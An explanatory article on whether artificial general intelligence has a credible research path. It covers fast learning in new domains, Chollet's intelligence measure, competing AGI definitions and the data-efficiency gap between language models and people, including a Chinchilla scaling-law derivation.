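# Is there a credible research path to artificial general intelligence? The dispute over fast learning in new domains

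## The argument that no known method leads to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions differ on whether such a system must learn as efficiently as people do, and this accounts for much of the disagreement about how close AGI is. People become competent at unfamiliar kinds of work from little experience. A new employee learns an office's software, its customs and the boss's unstated preferences within a few months, mostly by trying things and noticing what goes wrong. Some people have long argued that no known AI method learns like this, that researchers do not agree on how to build one that would, and that general AI therefore has no credible research path yet.

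### How developers train and release current models

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's output is useful. Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights.

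Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model receives huge amounts of text and other data and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. An algorithm then calculates which way to nudge each weight to reduce the errors.

Reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, many times. A checking program or a human judge scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the behaviour behind the good ones more likely. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described RL as a way of manufacturing data. Developers use computing power to find successful attempts, then train the model to predict them. The model must already have some chance of finding a right answer, or there is nothing to reinforce, so companies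 also buy worked examples from human experts. Developers now get a growing share of their gains from training after the initial stage, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

When a company releases a model, it normally fixes the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, points out that a user's praise or correction does not change them. Fixing the weights prevents malicious users from retraining the product through their conversations. It also avoids catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose earlier abilities when it is trained on something new.

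A released model can still adapt within a session by using its context. The context is the material in its current input, such as instructions, examples, documents and the conversation so far. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar format, a model will often produce the next one correctly. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. By early 2026, several models could take in one to two million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Two million tokens is roughly 25 novels. The adaptation disappears with the context unless other software has saved it.

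That other software, called the harness, gives the model tools such as a web browser, keeps notes and files between sessions, and passes the model's actions to the environment it is working in. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is normally reading stored text the harness has put back into its context. Transformer compares this with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

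### The argument in four steps

Writers phrase the argument differently, but its skeleton is this:

1. General AI must learn new domains about as fast as people do.
2. Present methods do not learn that fast.
3. Researchers do not agree on a method that would.
4. So general AI has no credible research path yet, and nobody can read its arrival date off current trends.

The demand for human-like speed is partly a claim about what "general intelligence" means. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states: "General intelligence means learning fast." (Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power.) Its example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after, by the writer's estimate, more than 2,500 times as much play as a professional needs. AlphaStar's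 win rate then levelled off. Some leading players guessed that this was because the league is small, so the same people kept meeting AlphaStar and learned to beat it, while it did not adapt to them. The evidence is anecdotal, as the writer admits, but it illustrates how a person can usually adjust a skill when the situation changes, while a fixed program may be unable to.

Some of the people who built present methods support the claim that they fall short. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means coping with cases unlike those in the training data.

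The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because researchers who doubt that scaling is enough may still favour another method, and one of those methods could work even if the field disagrees about which. Some methods may also be secret. When asked in the same interview how a machine might learn as people do, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely.

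### What would count as a credible path

The conclusion depends on the meaning of "credible". Here, a research path is credible if there is a known method, there is evidence that the method improves with effort, and somebody can describe a solution to every missing step. A credible path may still be expensive or fail, and it may leave questions open if somebody can say what would settle them.

The Moon programme is a fair test, because NASA wrote down what it knew before President Kennedy committed the country to a landing. In February 1961 George Low, NASA's head of manned space flight, sent his superiors *A Plan for a Manned Lunar Landing*, the work of a small group he led, reprinted in *Project Apollo*. The method was the chemical rocket, and the group described two ways of using it. NASA could launch six or seven of its planned Saturn rockets and refuel in Earth orbit, or launch a single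 much bigger rocket. As evidence that rockets were improving, the plan listed the payloads they could send beyond Earth's gravity: 750 pounds in 1961, 2,500 by 1963, 5,000 in 1964, and more than 15,000 by 1967. Most of these figures were forecasts, but they were based on engines already in development.

The third condition is the most interesting because the group had large gaps in its knowledge. In American tests, nobody had been weightless for longer than about a minute, and nobody knew how much shielding a crew would need against radiation. But NASA could describe how it would find out. It would expose people to weightlessness for minutes and then hours, and animals for days, and if weightlessness proved harmful, it would build artificial gravity into the spacecraft. Satellites would measure the radiation. Low's group concluded that "no invention or breakthrough" was necessary and forecast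 a landing between 1968 and 1971. Astronauts landed in 1969, using a different arrangement of rockets and rendezvous from the two in the plan.

The nuclear rockets in the same plan fail the test. They looked attractive, but they were still so much a matter of research that the group declined to give any date for manned use.

A better-known failure is the American "war on cancer" of the 1970s. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer research institute, compared it to attempting a Moon landing without Newton's laws (quoted on Bunk, a history site). Casadevall and Fang (2016) argue in *Moonshot Science* that the atomic bomb, Apollo and human genome projects had the basic science they needed, while the cancer programme did not. The article is an editorial, and they chose the cases knowing how each had ended, so the comparison illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

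One of their examples also weakens the pessimists' case. Physicists came to understand nuclear fission only in the late 1930s, so in 1935 an atomic bomb had no credible path under the definition above, yet one existed ten years later. In its careful form, the argument supports the claim that AGI has no path yet, but not the claim that it is far away. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). If AGI does need an idea as big as the transformer, the network design underneath LLMs, he takes the transformer's age when he wrote, nine years, as a rough guide to the wait for the next such idea.

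The definition narrows the dispute over general AI quite a lot. Pre-training and RL are known methods, and nobody seriously denies that they have improved with effort. People disagree about whether fast learning is like weightlessness in 1961, which was an open question with a programme of tests, or like cancer in 1971.

### Who has made the argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been making versions of this argument for years when he wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* for Scientific American in 2022. DeepMind had just released Gato, a single model that handled many different tasks, and one of the company's executives had announced that "the game is over". Marcus replied that the field was still stuck on two old problems, reliability and coping with unusual circumstances. His strongest example was a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards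 a worker carrying a stop sign. The system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but it failed to slow down for the unfamiliar combination until the driver intervened. Marcus called for basic research into systems that learn and reason at the same time, and he expected investment to dry up if the core problems stayed unsolved. Investment has continued, and whether that counts against his diagnosis or only against his forecast depends on how far one thinks the problems have been solved since.

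Patel makes a different complaint in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick clips and draft essays with him for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten, and it bothered him that they didn't improve. He compares training them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending that student away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next. No set of notes would be good enough, yet this is roughly how a user has to teach a model with fixed weights.

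Patel grants that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries did not preserve what the model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would compress a long session into a short text and then undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel wants continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring lasting skills from new experience without losing old ones, but he could see "no obvious way" to fit it into current models.

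Patel does not conclude that AGI is remote, however. He would have bet at even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he noted that AI companies were paying heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. This is a bit too simple, since it can be cheaper to teach a common skill once, centrally, even to a fast learner. Patel concedes this for common tools, but answers that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, or even to one laboratory's way of preparing microscope slides.

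Patel's evidence is one person's experience with the models of mid-2025, and critics challenged it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, noted that if a few rewritten paragraphs could teach a model Patel's style, he could supply a collection of them at the start of every session. A code comment could record the reason for an optimisation. These are sensible fixes for anything a person can write down, but they do little for a skill like playing the saxophone, which is hard to teach through written instructions.

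Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a deeper objection in a reply to the June essay. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each update, but he argues that both gaps are a matter of degree and are shrinking. If he is right, learning on the job as people do would not require a new method.

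The forum writer has the longest list of missing steps. A companion post from November 2025 names six unsolved problems:

- hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into nested sub-tasks
- continual learning
- learning from video as well as models learn from text
- data efficiency
- generalisation
- reliability

The forum writer denies that LLMs have made progress on any of them and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. The argument depends largely on data efficiency. A system that never stopped learning, but needed thousands of times more practice than a person, would still fall behind whenever its work changed. Developers cannot always supply the extra practice. For instance, very few recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, because the sessions are private.

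Marcus stresses generalisation, Patel stresses learning on the job, and the forum writer stresses data efficiency above all, although Patel had moved towards data efficiency by June 2026. A model could gain one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might handle an unfamiliar road sign well but remember nothing of it the next day, or it might retain everything it encounters but still need a huge number of examples to learn from. An experiment that demonstrates one of these abilities therefore answers one of these critics but may not persuade the others.

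### Why the claim about present methods is contested in late 2026

Some people at the leading companies never accepted that the gap was fundamental. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seems, and that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a human-level learner would have to gather its own training data from new experience and work out for itself what problem it was solving. He said no system had yet shown that it could do this.

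Results from 2026 have made it harder to settle the disagreement by pointing at failures. Frontier models' scores rose sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, and AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems have made the forum writer's claim that no LLM had ever produced a correct new idea out of date. But these models had still trained on vastly more data than any person sees, and much of their adaptation to a new task happens in the context and the harness, with the weights unchanged. People who judge a learner only by how quickly it copes with a new task can therefore say that present methods are closing the gap, while those who also count its training data, or want the skill to last without notes, can say that the gap remains.

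## What it means to learn a new domain quickly

Learning a new domain quickly means becoming competent at an unfamiliar kind of task from about as little experience as a person needs. Most tests of AI measure only skill, and not the experience used to acquire it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to account for both in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper also introduced the first of the ARC tests, a series that includes ARC-AGI-3.

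### Chollet's measure

Chollet objected that developers can "buy" skill by writing knowledge into a program or by supplying huge amounts of practice. IBM's engineers wrote chess knowledge into Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person learns well, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a machine.

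Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In simplified form:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks.
- ω (omega) is how much the person doing the measuring values the task.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill the system has to reach.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge plus the simplest behaviour that worked in practice.
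- P stands for priors, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start.
- E is experience, the useful new information that practice put in front of the system, relative to the size of the solution. It can exceed 1, because information counts again each time the system fails to absorb it.

The full formula also averages over possible courses of training, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets less credit.

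Chollet measures GD, P and E by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that plays a certain game well enough is 1,000 bits long, and a system starts with knowledge that would supply 200 of those bits, its P is 0.2.

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of the three. In one of Chollet's illustrations, a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, which lies at −0.1 and is true. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, though it is longer. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the training examples needs a lot of rewriting to work on later ones.

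Now take three systems that reach the same score on the 1,000-bit game. The numbers are invented. The first two start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, and each try offers them 20 useful bits that they don't yet have. The quick learner needs 50 tries. The slow learner absorbs almost nothing from each try and needs 5 million. For both, 400 bits would still be missing from the simplest program that did perfectly in practice, even with their starting knowledge added. The third system's developer wrote the complete solution into it. Setting ω and θ to 1 gives these results:

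| System | Tries | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 50 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Slow learner | 5,000,000 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.000004 |
| Pre-programmed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quick learner scores about 83,000 times higher than the slow one, although an observer would see no difference in their play. The pre-programmed system scores zero because it had nothing left to work out, which makes the top of the fraction zero. The bottom of the fraction barely lowers its score, since its priors and experience add up to less than the quick learner's.

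The result depends on when one starts counting experience. If counting starts when a language model first meets the game, everything it gained in pre-training is a prior, and only the part relevant to the game matters. Even if the model had read the whole web, that prior would add at most 1 to the denominator. If counting starts earlier, when the model's weights are random, pre-training is experience, and the total may be enormous. The same choice arises with people, since an adult brings decades of experience to a new game, while a newborn has only what evolution provided. Two people can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model learned quickly.

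No general procedure can find the shortest program that does a job, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be calculated. Chollet advises comparing systems with similar prior knowledge, on tasks that are new to them, to see which needs less experience to reach the same skill. The formula also ignores computing power, time and energy, though Chollet accepts that they could be added. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only this kind of efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one manifestation of it. That is enough for the argument about research paths, which requires only that fast learning be necessary for general AI, not sufficient.

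### Four abilities that can come apart

People often treat four abilities as one when they talk about fast learning. Suppose a cook from a French restaurant takes a job in a Japanese one.

- Sample efficiency is how much skill the cook gains from a given amount of practice, such as a week of dinners.
- Transfer is how far the French training helps.
- Continual learning is whether the cook goes on mastering Japanese dishes and can still make a hollandaise a year later.
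- Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well the cook copes with conditions unlike any in training, such as an evening when the gas fails.

A system can have one of these and lack another. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores every situation it meets with the right response, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Because it keeps every entry, it has a crude kind of continual learning. But it needs examples packed densely across the whole game, which makes it very sample-inefficient, and it fails in any situation far from all of them.

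The opposite case is an agent that learns quickly but keeps nothing in its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that works out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying short batches of actions. It records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. Its weights aren't trained on the test games, so deleting the files and clearing the context would erase what it had learned about them.

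Sample efficiency doesn't require transfer from other domains. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network on about 1,000 visual puzzles, with no pre-training on other data, and it solved 44% of a public test set.

Transfer can occur without continual learning, as when a network that knows English learns French faster because of it but loses some of its English in the process. It can also occur without out-of-distribution generalisation. A network trained on photographs may need fewer examples to learn to read X-rays, then fail on images from another hospital's scanner. A clerk who memorises a spreadsheet procedure from one demonstration has learned it very efficiently, but may not be able to follow it after somebody moves a column.

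Continual learning requires more than memory. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the missing pieces of AGI, points out that a system might store and retrieve experiences perfectly without getting better at anything. A home robot should remember which plants it watered last week, but to learn from the experience, it would also have to notice which ones were wilting and change its routine.

### Which definitions of AGI require fast learning

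*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. One is the ability to perform many tasks chosen in advance, and another is the capacity to learn any task. Definitions of AGI differ in much the same way.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a system that learns slowly is not AGI, however skilled it becomes.

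Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask instead whether a system matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and gave each a weight of 10%. They then scored two OpenAI models:

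| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

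Two of the ten abilities in this definition involve fast learning. On-the-spot reasoning includes a card-sorting test, in which the test-taker works out an unstated rule from being told whether each choice is right. Long-term memory storage includes recalling a story from the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. These tasks require small amounts of learning, and nothing in the list measures how long a system would take to learn a trade. A system might therefore score 100% and still need far more practice than an apprentice.

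The zero for memory storage led critics to question how the scores are weighted. A system with perfect marks elsewhere and no lasting memory would score 90%, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores so that a severe weakness counts for more. With a geometric mean, for example, a single zero makes the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for 100%, so the criticism is mainly about whether 90% would be close. They also warn against mistaking a workaround for the missing ability. Long contexts can substitute for lasting memory for a while, but they judged in 2025 that this would not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. The scores and that judgement both predate the models of 2026.

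Occupational definitions of AGI are based only on what a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that forecasters use a similar threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. A company could in principle meet that threshold by training a system on millions of examples of each job. That would not satisfy Chollet, who holds, according to The Decoder, that general intelligence means facing any new task and solving it independently. But the occupational definitions may require more learning than they appear to. If most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge, as Dwarkesh Patel argues, nobody can supply all the training in advance.

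Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence about whether the systems replace workers.

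By September 2026, ARC Prize had reported that GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed "the AGI era". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, saw a major advance in rapid learning but no evidence yet that the model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. So a model can now look closer to AGI by learning speed, at least in one family of games, than by the jobs it can do, whereas a year earlier the pessimists based their case on the opposite pattern.

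In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose abandoning the term AGI. They would replace it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This keeps Chollet's emphasis on learning but drops human performance as the target. They also reject the goal of one system that does everything, such as both protein folding and laundry, because they expect specialized systems to perform better.

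If engineers have to design and train each specialist, part of the adaptability belongs to the engineers. Chollet makes this point about hand-written programs, which he considers no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Under the proposal, researchers would need to measure how quickly the whole process produces a new specialist and how much human work it takes.

### Whether people learn quickly everywhere

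Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" because they think human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and people then mistook the tasks they can do for all possible tasks. Their best-known example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. A program on an ordinary computer can play far better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

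Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply fits this dispute well, since fast learning is about what a learner can do with limited time and data. The chess example is weaker because it shows a limit on how well people play, rather than how quickly they learn. Carlsen reached that limit after far fewer games than a self-taught program needs to reach the same level, so by Chollet's measure he may still be the better learner.

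Chollet has better evidence that human learning is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve navigation and packing puzzles in two dimensions, find them harder in three, and effectively cannot solve them in four. The No Free Lunch theorem makes some specialisation unavoidable. It shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so how quickly a learner picks up a particular problem depends on how well its assumptions fit that problem.

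But the assumptions people are born with fit a surprisingly wide range of tasks. Chollet compares them with the human body, which evolved for the savanna but can swim across a lake or climb Everest. Similarly, people can learn to play the piano or do linear algebra, though they didn't evolve to do either. So "as fast as a person" is a meaningful standard for the kinds of task people can learn, and that is the range that matters for the argument about general AI. A machine could meet this standard even if it were as bad as people are at tasks in four dimensions.

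### New to whom

A child learning chess for the first time is learning something new, even though millions of people already know the game. Chollet calls success in situations that the system itself hasn't met "system-centric" generalisation. This standard is reasonable for a person but leaves a loophole for a machine, since the developer may know the game and have built the answer into it. He therefore prefers "developer-aware" generalisation, which requires the situation to be new to the developer as well. ARC Prize adopts the same standard, and its competitions keep some test problems private.

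The standard is hard to enforce for a model trained on much of the web, because its developers don't know everything in its training data. Even if a particular puzzle isn't in that data, thousands like it may be. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's competition, the reasoning of frontier models still depended on how well their knowledge covered the area, and this had created new forms of benchmark contamination. How new a puzzle is to a model is a matter of degree, which is why Chollet's formula includes a term for generalisation difficulty.

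The argument only requires a domain to be new to the learner, not to everyone. A new employee can pick up the office software in a month without discovering anything. Conversely, an AI proof of a long-open problem is new to the whole world but is weak evidence of fast learning, because the system may have been trained on more mathematics than any person could read in a lifetime.

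## How much more data models need than people

A frontier language model trains on at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears or reads while growing up. People mostly disagree about what this gap means. Some take it as evidence that the brain learns in a fundamentally better way. Others think the gap would be much smaller if the comparison included evolution, sensory input and a lifetime of experience, or if the model were as large as a brain.

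### Words, miles and robot arms

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens in a frontier model's training data. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and anything above 200 trillion is more than a million times.

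The human figure is rough. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong forum post that argues against reading much into such ratios, puts it at 100 million words by age 12. But even a twofold error hardly matters when the gap is this large. Of the open models the post lists, Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on the most data, 40 trillion tokens, which is 200,000 times Patel's figure for a young adult.

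Driving gives a smaller ratio. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 years of growing up count as preparation, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles autonomously by mid-2026, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, so the ratios are roughly 70 and 3,600. Only Tesla's is in Patel's range. However, Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and neither company necessarily needed all the miles its cars drove.

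Patel's other example is robotics. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours, while robots running on their own models still couldn't do complex, open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a person already knows how to do a task like folding a shirt and only has to learn the controls, while the robot's model has to learn both.

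### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from the same text, so perhaps today's models are too small. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse does roughly the same job as a weight, a model would have to be about 20 times larger to match a brain.

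A formula from 2022 gives a way to test this idea. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a curve to the results. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
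- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of weights in the model.
- A and α (alpha) are constants that set how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how fast that part falls as N grows.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- B and β (beta) are constants that do the same for the data as A and α do for size.

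The team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. A β of 0.28 means that doubling the data removes only about 18% of the loss caused by having too little of it.

Size and data have separate terms in the formula, so enlarging the model can only remove the size term. To find out how much data that would save, we need to know how big the size term is to begin with. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed computing budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The first change lowers the size term by about α per cent, and the second raises the data term by about β per cent. At the best split, known as the compute-optimal point, the two effects cancel:

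α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes, and cut the data from D to some smaller amount D′ until the loss is back where it started:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

B cancels out, which leaves the factor by which the data can shrink:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 constants, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5, close to Patel's own rough figure of 10. A model 20 times larger, to match the size of the brain, would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Both reductions are small compared with the gap, which is a factor of at least 50,000.

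Estimates of the constants have changed since 2022, but the answer has changed little. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. It found that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, which the team confirmed. The refit puts α at 0.348 and β at 0.366, which lowers the factor from 8.5 to 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web text, with both exponents set equal, and got 0.353 for both, which also gives 7.1.

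These decimals make the law look more certain than it is. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for other curves that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard one. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Extending the law to an infinitely large model is an even longer extrapolation. Still, the constants would have to be badly wrong for the argument from size to hold. When the exponents are equal, the saving in data is a factor of 2^(1/β), so a millionfold saving would require exponents of about 0.05.

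A more serious problem is that the derivation starts from the compute-optimal point, and frontier models are far from it. Developers make models smaller and train them for longer because small models are cheaper to run. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data for their size. At 100 times, the data term has already shrunk by a factor of 100^β, so a larger share of the remaining loss comes from size. The factor becomes (1 + (β/α) × 100^β)^(1/β), which is about 140 with the 2022 constants. Patel's June essay therefore understates what size could do for the most heavily trained models. Even so, a factor of 140 would reduce a gap of 50,000 only to about 360, and a gap of a million to about 7,000.

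All this holds for one type of network, trained in one way on one mixture of text. Another method could have a different curve, and Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The law also covers only how well a model predicts text. According to the LessWrong post, language models were already better than people at guessing the next token by 2022, so the law holds fixed a prediction score that people don't reach or need.

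Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far computing power can make up for limited data. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a young adult, with no limit on computing power. With the usual recipe, making the models larger or repeating the text more often eventually made them worse, because they began to memorise it. A model with 1.4 billion weights ended up worse at predicting new text than one with 600 million. The team prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by steadily pulling every weight towards zero. For the largest models, the best setting was 30 times the usual one.

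They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one big model. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would match the usual recipe trained on 5.17 times as much text, even if the usual recipe had unlimited computing power. Better methods can therefore save more data than increasing model size alone, but this saving is also small compared with the gap between models and people.

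The LessWrong post collects other savings of this kind. In a 2025 experiment, Yang and colleagues taught a model to write a new document based on a related one, then used it to produce extra training text from a fixed collection. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Repeating the same text up to four times is also nearly as good as having four times as much. Developers have had little reason to use such methods while fresh text was plentiful, so today's ratios partly reflect that abundance. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied under the post that repetition is irrelevant to a comparison with people, because someone replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new at the time, so replay replaces some of their experience and doesn't add to it.

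### Evolution and the genome

People are born with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random weights. Perhaps the model needs its trillions of tokens only to make up for that difference.

Patel replies that the genome is too small for this. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four, which takes two bits to record. At one byte per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up more than 6,000 times as much space.

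So babies can't be born with anything like a trained model's weights, but they could be born with an excellent way of learning, because the instructions for one can be short. Patel suggests that evolution found good training settings and loss functions, which define what the brain should treat as an error. The LessWrong post considers inborn rewards, such as curiosity, pain and the wish for company, which may steer children towards experiences that teach them a lot. It adds that curiosity may be simple enough for researchers to rediscover, but drives that evolution tuned more finely could take a lot of computing power to recreate.

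This version of the objection is more plausible, but it doesn't help the case for present methods much. If people learn quickly because evolution found a better learning method, then developers are missing that method, as the pessimists have said.

### Sight, sound and touch

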